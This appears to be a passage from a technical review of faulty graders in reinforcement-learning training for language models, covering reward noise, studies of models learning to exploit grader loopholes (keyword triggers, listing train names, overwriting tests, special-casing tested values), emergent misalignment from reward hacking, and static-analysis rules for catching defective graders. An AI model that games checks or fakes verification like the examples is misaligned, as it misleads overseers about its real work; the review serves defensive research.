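Gupta and Joshi use J to measure grader quality. If f and r are the same at every level, the slope of the measured line is J times the slope for a sound grader, so a worse grader is less likely to pass the test. But it may still pass. If the true success rate falls from 90% to 10% and the grader accepts half of wrong answers, the measured rate falls from 95% to 55%, which is easy to detect with enough puzzles.

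The test also provides little evidence about mistakes that the solver and the grader share, and here both come from the same model. It also needs tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted, which is easy for a grid but much harder for a request to fix one particular bug.

### Checking the judge

*Agent World Model in the Wild* describes a filter in which six agents attempt each task, three of them with a hint, and at least one must succeed. The grader must also agree on all six attempts with two judges, a language model and an agent that inspects the final state. If both judges were perfect and the solvers succeeded 10% of the time, a grader that accepts half of wrong answers would agree with the judges on all six attempts less than 3% of the time. But the judges are not perfect, and the inspecting agent runs on GLM-5.2, the same model that wrote the grader.

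The pipeline then uses a counterfactual probe to test whether the inspecting agent accepts false claims. It tells the agent the opposite of the grader's verdict and asks it to investigate again. The task passes only if the agent still reaches the grader's verdict. This removes tasks on which the agent is easily swayed, but it does not test the grader directly. If the agent makes the same mistake as the grader and repeats it after the probe, the task still passes.

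Training results don't settle which of these checks matter, because much of the variation may be noise. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on training sets that were each built with one check missing. Without the probe, the model's average score on four test sets fell from 31.9% to 27.9%. Without the requirement that the grader fail on the untouched state, it fell to 24.1%. But that requirement led to only 0.05 revisions per task in the full pipeline, so a drop of nearly eight points is hard to explain. Removing the solvability requirement even raised one of the four scores, from 38.5% to 44.9%.

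### What evidence is there?

Nobody seems to have measured the bias directly. That would mean checking every grader in a pool by another method, then comparing the share of lenient graders before and after filtering.

The closest evidence comes from *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examined 349 rejected submissions to Terminal-Bench that had reached the stage of trial runs. A language model read the review discussions and labeled the reasons for rejection:

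| Reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Hackable grader | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent task | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Over-strict grader or too hard | 10% |

If every task had the average pass rate of its group, a filter requiring at least one pass in four attempts would keep 88% of the tasks with hackable graders and 34% of those in the bottom row. This difference is in the direction expected from the arithmetic. But the bottom row combines over-strict graders with tasks that were too hard, and reviewers may have called a task too hard because agents rarely passed it. The table also has no row for sound tasks, which would be the most important comparison.

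Rajan looked at 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests come from human developers. A task counted as hackable if Claude Sonnet 5.5 could write a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed the 28 hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks with the same human difficulty rating.

Most of this gap has an explanation other than the bias. Claude can show that a task is hackable only if it can pass the tests, which is easier on some tasks than on others. It passed the tests on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and the gap between those 32 and the rest was nearly as large, at 27.1 points. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets containing the same number of passable tasks, the difference was no longer statistically clear (p = 0.09). Combining three runs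 of the attack gave a clearer result (p = 0.014), so weak tests probably do raise pass rates somewhat, an effect Rajan calls "real but modest".

Rajan also checked training data that had already been filtered. SWE-smith released 5,016 attempts used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan set aside the patches that matched the reference, then ran 873 of the others and the reference on the same inputs. Of the 873 patches, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task described. A language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and most of the others to be harmless. One of the wrong patches contained a special case for the exact value that the test checked, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

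A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and added 32 more, so the rate could be between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labeled any of the cases. Excluding the patches that matched the reference also makes the rate slightly higher than it would be for the whole collection.

The same method found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%) from R2E-Gym, another training set, and 9 among 384 (2.3%) from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Rajan does not say who wrote the tests in the three collections. The audits show that selecting attempts by their test results lets wrong fixes into training data. They cannot show whether the selection favored tasks with lenient tests, because they did not cover the tasks it left out.

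## What do these defects do to a model trained on them?

A defect's effect on a model depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce the attempts that the grader misjudges. Wrong fixes in the training data, like those in the SWE-smith collection, may barely affect the model, while an error that starts out rare can destroy its ability to do the task.

### The reward gap

If a grader's false-rejection rate is r and its false-pass rate is f, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability f. On average, correct work therefore earns more by

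J = (1 − r) − f

The average reward for correct attempts minus the average for wrong ones is J, the same J that measures grader quality. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows how this difference affects training with GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives a difference in average advantage of J/σ. Training therefore favors correct attempts if J is positive, wrong attempts if J is negative, and neither if J is zero.

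Suppose that a model attempts the monthly-totals task eight times and two attempts are correct:

| Grader | Attempts accepted | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 correct | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Random errors | 1 correct, 1 wrong | +0.58 | −0.19 |
| Accepts everything | All 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One loophole | 2 correct, 1 wrong | +1.29 | −0.43 |

With random errors, J is 1/2 − 1/6, or one third, and the gap between the last two columns is a third of what it is under the sound grader. The errors affect different attempts each time, so over many groups the model still moves towards correct work, though more slowly, whereas it learns nothing from the grader that accepts everything.

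The last row is the original monthly-totals grader, which passes an agent that never creates the file. One of the six wrong attempts does nothing, and the other five each get a total wrong. The attempt that did nothing receives +1.29, exactly as much as a correct one, even though J is high, at 5/6. If none of the eight attempts were correct, it would receive +2.65 and be the only behavior that training reinforced. As the model produces more attempts that do nothing, the false-pass rate rises, and if every wrong attempt did nothing, J would be zero.

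### Random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests of unstated authorship, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

| J | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
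| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs. False passes did more damage than false rejections at the same J, probably in part because advantages are divided by σ. When correct programs are rare and the grader rejects most of them, few attempts in a group pass, so each one that does gets a large advantage.

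The theory predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but these runs were too short to confirm it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Sampling many more attempts per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise. Many training runs also penalize a model for straying from its starting version, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a level that depends on J.

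Models differ in how much noise they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by less than four points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still positive.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Most of the defects in earlier sections are systematic, meaning the grader makes the same mistake whenever a submission has a certain property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added such mistakes to an exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with each faulty version as the grader.

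| Fault | What the model learned to do | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector | Delayed, then recovered |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Get close enough | Stuck below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Open with the word, then do mostly correct arithmetic | Stuck below the normal level |
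| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Write Python-like code and make up its output | Collapsed |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The two keyword checks have the same flaw, but the model uses the two words in different kinds of answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would have given to the answers containing the trigger. If it is positive, the trigger tends to accompany correct work, and rewarding it does limited damage. If it is negative, a trigger that is common from the start leads to collapse, while rare triggers mostly fade away because correct answers displace them.

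The false-pass rate before training can be a poor guide to how much a grader will harm the model. In another version of their experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers the grader accepted, but the models ended up worse than with the full range, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest the one-sided range pushed the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

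Using the exact checker on every tenth step largely prevented the models from getting stuck. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Graders can contain loopholes that nobody planted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". The paper does not name the author of the grader, which checked only whether the proposed rule sorted the given trains correctly. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without stating any rule.

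The repaired grader renames the trains before applying the rule, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each grader, and scored both copies with both graders. For the copy trained with the original grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original grader's score kept rising while the repaired grader's score stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the repaired grader, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but a test that stopped at step 200 would have missed the problem.

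### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The best-controlled test of naturally occurring false passes found almost no damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the benchmark MBPP. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. The original tests date from 2021, and the paper does not say who wrote them. In the other arm, the reward came from about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the groups of eight attempts, the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data.

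On 292 held-out tasks, also graded with the extra tests, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). By the preregistered standard, this rules out a loss of 1.5 points or more from training on the original tests. But training on those tests produced a reward 8.37 points higher, so anyone watching the training reward would have overestimated the model.

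Zhang audited all 2,821 of these false passes and judged 47.6% to be wrong programs. The rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as faulty tests or inputs that the task did not allow. In about 12% of groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false pass, so only false passes received a positive advantage.

Even so, false passes did not become more common during training. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and its samples predicted fairly well which tasks would leak. Two other small models showed similar patterns. Their false passes showed no detectable increase over 800-step runs either, though the test for one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise.

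The likely reason is that the model could learn nothing general from these errors. A mistake that gets past three tests of one function usually won't get past the tests of the next. Even on the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 accepted programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. By contrast, writing "python" worked on every sum, and listing the trains worked on every puzzle.

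### How easily the model finds the loophole

A loophole affects training only if some attempt uses it. If a model uses it in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain one that does. At a rate of 1%, about 8% of groups do, and at 10%, more than half do.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed for studying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The test bed has about 750 coding problems, 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader, and a secure grader for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out each weakness. Yet Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for weaknesses. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at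 the task that had bugs but passed weak tests.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still succeeded about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. Since models with similar ability to exploit graders can differ this much in how often they do it unasked, it is risky to call a grader safe because one model didn't exploit its loophole.

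At the other extreme, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model for which 56.2% of the responses that passed the tests were hacks. GRPO raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled responses, and all five runs showed the same pattern.

Far fewer examples can start the process. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. This is a reason to worry about wrong fixes in fine-tuning data even if they do little harm at first.

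An experiment can also find no harm because little training took place. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the starting model had already mastered the task and training skipped 124 of 150 steps, so the flat results are weak evidence about the grader.

### What this means for agents

Findings of small and large effects can therefore both be right. The MBPP study measured scattered errors that gave the model being trained little to exploit systematically, while the train puzzles and the "python" check each had one trick that worked everywhere. Graders written by a single model could resemble either case. If the grader-writing model's mistakes vary from task to task, they may mostly slow learning. If it habitually wraps its checks in an exception handler that returns success, doing nothing is rewarded on thousands of tasks. No experiment seems to have compared these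 two cases at the same overall error rate.

There is little evidence on agent tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agent graders, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Abrich cites an anonymous conference submission, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, in which making half of the training graders over-permissive lowered true capability by 7 points. That is far more than the 0.20 points on MBPP, but the two figures come from different tasks and probably different kinds of leniency. Abrich's one-sentence summary gives no details of the models or the graders, so the 7-point figure cannot serve as a general estimate.

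*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents did worse on average after training on 3,500 randomly chosen command-line environments than after training on a filtered set. The random set included graders with leaked answers or missing checks, and graders that rejected correct work. Filtering probably changed the mix of tasks too, so the difference is not due to the graders alone. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, training on unrepaired websites gave weak results because faults in the sites caused many attempts to fail. Unlike a rule against English, an impossible task gives the model no way to avoid rejection.

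### Effects beyond the training tasks

Learning to exploit graders may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to hack production coding environments also acted against their developers' intentions outside the hacked tasks. Zhang cites later work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training with an accurate reward cut hacking to 3% but left the ability to hack intact, so a low hacking rate does not prove that a model has unlearned how to hack. The MBPP false passes may not carry the same risk, because the wrong programs look like honest attempts rather than cheating, but Zhang did not test for wider misalignment.

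## Which defects can static rules catch?

Many grading defects are visible in the code, so a pipeline can look for them before any agent attempts the task. Static analysis finds properties of a program by examining its code without running it. A tool finds more when it analyzes more of the code's meaning. The simplest tools match patterns, better ones trace where values come from, and the most thorough ones prove that a condition is always true.

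### Matching text or syntax

A plain text search for `eval(` finds the dangerous call described earlier. It also finds `retrieval(` and `model.eval()`, a harmless command in machine-learning code. Better tools first parse the code into a syntax tree, which records what is a function call, what is an assignment and so on, and then search the tree. Semgrep is a free tool of this kind. This Semgrep rule finds handlers that discard every error:

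```yaml
rules:
  - id: discarded-error
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: This handler discards every error, including failed checks.
    pattern: |
      try:
        ...
      except Exception:
        pass
```

The three dots stand for any code. The rule matches the monthly-totals grader, but it would stop matching if someone replaced `pass` with a print statement.

Linters, which are programs that look for common coding mistakes, already have rules for several of the defects. In the Python linter Pylint:

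- `broad-exception-caught` reports a handler that catches `Exception`, unless the handler raises an error itself.
- `comparison-with-itself` reports `total == total`.
- `using-constant-test` reports `if True`, and `condition-evals-to-constant` reports `if status == "done" or "complete"`.
- `assert-on-tuple` reports an assertion with misplaced parentheses.

Bandit, a linter for security problems, reports calls to `eval`, handlers that contain only `pass`, and every `assert`.

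These rules check how code is written, not what it computes. For example, `comparison-with-itself` misses a comparison against an "expected" total that the grader computed from the agent's file ten lines earlier. It also reports `x != x`, which is a correct way to test for NaN.

### Tracing where values come from

Data-flow analysis follows a value from where it enters the program to the places that use it. Taint analysis, its security version, starts from untrusted values, called sources, and reports any path to a sensitive place, called a sink. For the `eval` defect, the source is the submission and the sink is the call to `eval`.

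Graders don't fit this scheme neatly, because the submission is supposed to affect the score. A rule that reported every path from the agent's files to the score would report every working grader. The other side of the comparison is a better sink:

```text
source:  any file that the agent can write
sink:    the expected value in a comparison that affects the score
report:  any path from the source to the sink
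```

In the monthly-totals grader, this rule flags the line that reads `data/expected.json` from the workspace. It accepts the later version, which computes the totals from a private copy of the orders. The grader's code doesn't show which folders the agent can write to, so someone has to give the tool a list. Without the list, the tool can still find expected values that the grader derives from the submission.

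A second rule checks for vacuous graders by requiring the verdict to depend on the submission. To apply it, the tool has to follow branches as well as assignments. In the monthly-totals grader, the variable `success` is only ever set to the constants `True` and `False`, and the agent's numbers determine which assignment runs. A tool that follows only assignments would wrongly report that the submission has no effect. Following branches fixes this but produces more false alarms, because so much code comes after a branch.

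Data flow can also separate harmful exception handlers from harmless ones. In CUA-Gym, the pipeline for desktop and web tasks, the prompt requires the grader-writing model to wrap every scoring component in `try` and `except`. One published grader has five handlers that catch `Exception`. Its score starts at 0 and rises only after a check passes, so an error never adds points. The monthly-totals grader's result starts at `True`, so an error leaves it passing. Pylint reports the handlers in both graders.

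### Proving that a check cannot fail

Some conditions are always true for reasons that no pattern shows. In the monthly-totals grader, a type checker can work out from the `isinstance` assertion that `result is not None` always holds. Other cases need reasoning about numbers. Z3 is a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of constraints or proves that none exist. A rule can use it to report any check that no input could fail:

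```python
from z3 import Int, Not, Solver

rows = Int("rows")
solver = Solver()
solver.add(rows >= 0)         # no list has a negative length
solver.add(Not(rows >= 0))    # could the check "rows >= 0" fail?
print(solver.check())         # prints "unsat": it could not
```

No published system seems to do this for graders. The nearest example concerns short Python programs that control a steel-rolling mill, most of them written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) audited 174 of these programs with static analysis, Z3 proofs and tests on generated inputs. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program and proved key safety properties for all 174. Yet the best-scoring program stalled under unfamiliar operating conditions. No proof failed, because none of the properties required the program to make progress.

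A proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. "This check can fail" is a useful requirement because it applies to almost every grader, whatever the task.

### CUA-Gym's six forbidden patterns

The most specific published rules for model-written graders come from CUA-Gym. Wang and colleagues scan each grader as soon as the Discriminator, the agent that writes it, has finished. The scan combines text patterns with a search of the syntax tree, and it forbids six things:

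1. Setting a verification flag to true without computing anything.
2. Giving a flag a constant value and later awarding points for it, with no evaluation in between.
3. Returning a fixed score of 0.5 or 1.0 on the success path without inspecting the environment.
4. Awarding points because a file exists, without checking any property of its contents.
5. Using Python's `subprocess` module to run other programs, because their results are hard to reproduce and easy to fake.
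6. Awarding points after a comment that asserts a check, when no code performs it.

Wang and colleagues saw such graders in early prototypes, when the Discriminator could still read the scripts that build the finished state. They give two examples, a direct Boolean assignment and bare existence scoring:

```python
chart_verified = True
if chart_verified:
    score += 0.5

if os.path.exists('/home/user/report.xlsx'):
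    score += 0.3
```

Reading the chart's type, data range and titles from the workbook fixes the first defect, and checking the report's contents fixes the second.

A match ends the round, and the pipeline sends the name of the matched pattern back to the Discriminator, which rewrites the grader. Running a grader on the two virtual machines takes about 15 minutes, so catching a bad one beforehand saves time.

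The first example would have failed even without the scan, because it awards 0.5 in every state and the pipeline requires a score of 0 for the untouched machine. But the scan also catches bare existence scoring, which the pipeline's first run of the grader can miss. The report is missing at the start and present at the end, so a grader that gave all its points for existence would meet both score conditions.

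Wang and colleagues do not report how many graders matched the scan's patterns, which patterns were most common, how many alarms were false, or how many bad graders the scan missed. They also do not say how often the rewritten grader contained a real check, and they report no training run without the scan for comparison.

Some of the published graders show what can get past it:

- A chart grader awards 0.3 for the presence of any chart. The existence rule covers files, not objects inside them.
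- A grader for employee numbers, which should have five digits, searches each formula for `00000`. A formula that pads to six digits contains that text too, and would get full marks. Comparing the whole format code would fix this.
- An expense grader describes one check in its opening comment as "=D*F verification formulas". The code accepts any formula with an equals sign and an asterisk, so it should also check which columns the formula uses.
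- A file-sorting grader awards full marks if each file exists in its new folder and is gone from the desktop. Empty files with the right names would pass. Comparing each file's contents with the original would prevent that.

The last grader appears to break the fourth rule as written. The scan may have missed it because the code stores the results of `os.path.exists` in variables first, or the team may have allowed it because moving files is the whole task.

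The ban on `subprocess` suits graders that read documents, but it would not work for most coding tasks, where the grader has to run the agent's program.

### BenchJack's static tools

BenchJack, the benchmark-auditing program, comes from a different group, Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley. Its coding agent has five static tools to help it map a benchmark and search for flaws:

| Tool | What it examines | Flaws it looks for |
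|---|---|---|
| More than 30 Semgrep rules | Benchmark code | All eight classes |
| Bandit | Python code | Execution of submitted data |
| Dockerfile analyzer | Container recipes and shell scripts | Poor isolation, shipped answers, excessive permissions |
| Trust mapper | Syntax trees, for file reads and writes that cross between agent and grader | Poor isolation, execution of submitted data, trust in untrusted output |
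| Hadolint | Container recipes | Excessive permissions |

The tools that read container recipes may be the most valuable, because isolation failures tend to affect whole benchmarks and may not be visible in the grader's own file. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) includes a rule for configuration files that reports services whose ports are open on every network interface. Hadolint has a rule for the shell-pipe mistake that hides failed tests, but it applies it to container recipes, not to test scripts.

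The BenchJack team instructs its agent to treat each report as a lead and read the surrounding code. The team warns the agent about false alarms, especially from the rules for model judges and weak string matching, and says the tools will certainly miss some flaws. The team thinks fixed rules are weakest at catching logic errors, such as judges that a submission can steer and checks that pass even when the required property is absent.

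MLE-Bench is an example of the second kind. A wrapper catches any error during scoring and returns no score, which later code does not treat as a failure. The paper does not name the wrapper's author. A syntax rule finds the handler, but seeing the harm requires following the missing score into the code that classifies results. The fix is for that code to treat a missing score as a failure or an invalid run.

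BenchJack's checklist also covers whether a grader calls the validation functions it imports. A linter can check this, since unused imports are among the easiest things to detect.

The audit's results group the 219 flaws by class and severity, not by the tool that found them, so they don't show how much the static rules added to what the coding agent found by reading.

### The monthly-totals grader, line by line

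Applied to the original monthly-totals grader, the three kinds of analysis give these results:

| Line | What a rule can report | Is there a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| `success = True` | Syntax: a constant assigned to a flag | Only in combination with the handler |
| `result = json.load(...)` | Nothing, since the agent is supposed to write this file | No |
| `assert isinstance(result, dict)` | Bandit reports every `assert` | Yes, because the handler discards the failure |
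| `assert len(result) == 12 or result is not None` | Types: always true | Yes |
| `# months look like "2025-01"` | Nothing | Yes, the instruction never states this format |
| `expected = json.load(...)` | Data flow with a path list: the agent can write the expected totals | Yes |
| `for month in result` | Data flow: the submission determines how many comparisons run | Yes |
| `expected.get(month, 0)` | Syntax: a missing total becomes 0 | Yes, an invented month with a total of 0 passes |
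| `if abs(...) > 0.01` | Syntax: the refusal depends on a test that NaN never meets | Yes |
| `except Exception: pass` | Pylint and Bandit both report it | Yes |
| `return success` | Data flow: the initial `True` can arrive here without any comparison | Yes |

The unstated month format is the only defect that the rules miss entirely. The syntax rules alone would also miss the agent-writable answer file, the always-true assertion and the loop over the agent's own months. But this grader was invented using well-known defects, so the exercise makes the rules look more effective than they are.

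Some static rules would also flag the repaired grader. It ends in `return True`, which a crude version of the hardcoded-success rule would report even though the grader makes twelve comparisons first.

### What static analysis can find

The table below gives the simplest kind of analysis that could find each defect in this catalogue. The classification is based on how the defects work. Nobody seems to have tested rules for these defects on a large set of graders known to contain them.

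| Defect | Simplest analysis | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag set to true, or a comment in place of a check | Syntax rule | A trivial calculation hides it |
| Points for a file's existence | Syntax rule | False alarms when the task is to move a file |
| Condition that is always true as written | Syntax rule | Covers only known forms |
| Condition that is always true because of types or ranges | Type or constraint reasoning | Needs accurate types |
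| Check of format only | Data flow | Finds graders with no comparison, not weak comparisons |
| Expected value computed from the submission | Data flow | The path may cross several files |
| Test that checks its own stand-in | Data flow | Some stand-ins are legitimate |
| Loop over the submission's own items | Data flow | Must recognize a separate check for missing items |
| Assertion after a `return`, or in a misnamed test | Syntax rule | Needs the test runner's naming rules |
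| Assertion in a branch that the agent can avoid | Data flow | The other branch may also fail the submission |
| Error counted as a pass | Data flow | The effect may appear only in another program |
| Test result lost in a shell pipe | Syntax rule | Shell settings may come from elsewhere |
| Safeguard that silently switches off | Data flow | Someone must identify the safeguard |
| Grader that applies the reference patch | Data flow with a path list | The list must include the reference solution |
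| Grading fault recorded as a zero | Needs a specification | The code may not show who caused the error |
| NaN that passes a comparison | Syntax rule | Most matches never meet a NaN |
| Tolerance of the wrong size or kind | Needs a specification | Depends on what the number measures |
| Search for a word or number in longer text | Syntax rule | Many searches are legitimate |
| Equivalent expressions judged different, or the reverse | Needs a specification | Depends on which forms the task permits |
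| Comparison of only part of the result | Needs a specification | The missing part leaves no code |
| Duplicates merged in a dictionary | Syntax rule | Duplicates often do not matter |
| Unrequested changes that nobody checks | Needs a specification | Someone must decide which changes are harmless |
| High score for a constant answer | Needs a specification | Depends on the mix of test cases |
| Answer key in the workspace | Data flow with a path list | Misses copies that the grader does not use |
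| Fix in the repository history or online | Needs a specification | Configuration rules can still report an open network |
| Expected value in an error message | Data flow | Must know which messages reach the agent |
| Answer that the agent can compute with a supplied tool | Needs a specification | Depends on what the task forbids |
| Answer that the model remembers | Needs a specification | Even with one, the code holds no evidence |
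| Tests or reference answers that the agent can overwrite | Data flow with a path list | The list may be incomplete |
| Score read from a file that the agent could have written | Data flow with a path list | A process left running may write it later |
| Grader that executes submitted data | Syntax rule | Data flow is needed to rule out trusted input |
| Submission that can steer a model judge | Data flow | Markers around the answer do not guarantee safety |
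| Agent's own claim accepted as evidence | Data flow with a path list | The list must include the agent's messages |
| Test that imports a name absent from the task and the starting code | Syntax rule | Must compare the test with both |
| Other unstated requirement, or one solution taken as the only one | Needs a specification | The check itself looks normal |
| Guessed expected value | Needs a specification | A wrong constant looks like a right one |
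| Test that cannot run | Type or constraint reasoning | Misses absent files and services |

A syntax rule can find 10 of the 37 defects, though often with many false alarms. Finding another 16 requires data-flow analysis, type reasoning or constraint reasoning, and finding the remaining 11 requires knowledge that the grader's code does not contain. These counts don't measure how common each defect is.

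The rules are much better at finding lenient graders than over-strict ones. Most causes of false rejection are in the last group, because a check for something the task never requested looks like any other check. Solvability filters are worse at finding lenient graders, so using both methods should work better than using either alone.

### Why no tool can find everything

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioral property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

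No tool can always tell whether a grader will ever reject a submission. For any program, we can write a grader that first runs the program to the end, then rejects whatever the agent submitted. This grader rejects submissions only if the program finishes, so a tool that could always predict whether a grader will reject anything could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

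Rice's theorem is a minor obstacle in practice because it still allows a tool that sometimes returns "unknown" or flags a few harmless graders. Most graders are also short programs that loop over finite lists, which makes them easier to analyze than software in general.

Missing checks are a bigger problem. If a task requires leaving canceled orders out of the totals and the grader never tests this, there is no faulty line for a rule to match. In *FrogNano*'s pipeline, a model writes coding tasks with hidden tests. On average, 28.1% of the requirements in each task description matched at least one grading test in the first batch of tasks, and 37.6% did in the fifth. The project's existing tests may cover some of the remaining requirements, but missing checks are probably common. Finding them means comparing the grader with the instruction, which takes a person or a language model.

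### The cost of false alarms

When defects are rare, even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 graders have a defect, and a rule flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the others. It flags 18 faulty graders and 98 sound ones, so only 16% of the flagged graders have the defect.

A synthesis pipeline can afford to discard sound tasks that are flagged by mistake. Wang and colleagues estimate that a finished CUA-Gym task costs about $0.11 in model use and $0.32 in computing, so discarding 98 sound tasks would waste about $42. If the tasks were written by hand at $200 or more each, discarding them would waste at least $19,600, so someone would need to check each report instead.

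Accurate rules are harder to write for the log of an agent's actions than for grading code. A handler that turns errors into passes is a defect whatever its author intended, but the same command in an agent's log can be part of an honest attempt or a dishonest one. In the *ScienceIDE* review described earlier, a rule that treated every command aimed at the original projects as a successful fetch would have been right less than 5% of the time. False alarms also do more harm in logs, because penalizing honest attempts teaches the model to avoid legitimate work.

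### Graders written to satisfy the rules

A model that receives the name of the rule it broke can fix the defect or merely change the code until the rule stops matching. The second is often easier. Deleting the comment is enough to satisfy a rule against comments that assert a check. A rule against constant flags is almost as easy to satisfy:

```python
totals_verified = True                        # a syntax rule reports this
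totals_verified = len(result) >= 0            # only constraint reasoning does
totals_verified = isinstance(result, dict)    # a real check, but only of form
```

The third version can fail, so even a rule that looks for constant conditions would miss it. All three need the same repair, which is to compare with the right totals.

In CUA-Gym, the pressure to write such code is limited, because the model gets only a few rounds of feedback on each task and the pipeline does not train it to pass the scan. Training a model to write graders, with a clean scan as part of the reward, would make this pressure much stronger. One safeguard is to keep some rules out of both the feedback and the reward and use them only to count matches. If matches with the disclosed rules fall while matches with the hidden ones do not, the model is probably learning the rules instead of writing better checks.

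## What does a language model find by reading a grader?

A language model that reads the instruction alongside the grader can look for missing checks, which static rules cannot detect. For example, if the orders file marks some orders as canceled, a reader who understands the word may ask whether those orders belong in the monthly totals.

Other defects appear only when two files are compared. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grader searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". The paper does not name the grader's author. Several rounds of human review missed the mismatch, which the benchmark's creators later confirmed.

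A model's reports of defects in a grader need checking because the model has to guess what the task's author wanted. It may object to a deliberate choice, or describe a failure that another line of code prevents. Models also approve bad work, as the model judge in Rajan's repair experiments often did.

### The audit of Agents' Last Exam

In the Veritas study, Zhang and colleagues had a language-model agent, the auditor, read the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the source of several defects described earlier. Together the graders contain about 43,000 lines of code, or more than 500 per task.

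The auditor looks for the points at which a grader's verdict changes and writes submissions that fall on either side of them. It also reports suspected defects, called findings. Each finding then goes through up to three checks:

1. The file and line that the finding cites must exist and contain the code it describes.
2. A second agent, the refuter, sees only the finding and the source code and tries to prove the finding wrong. Any doubt counts as a refutation.
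3. If the finding can be expressed as a concrete submission, the team runs the real grader on it, after checking that the reference solution gets full marks. The finding is confirmed only if the submission gets the predicted score.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The auditor reported | 723 |
| Cited real code | 715 |
| Survived the refuter | 158 |
| The team executed | 70 |
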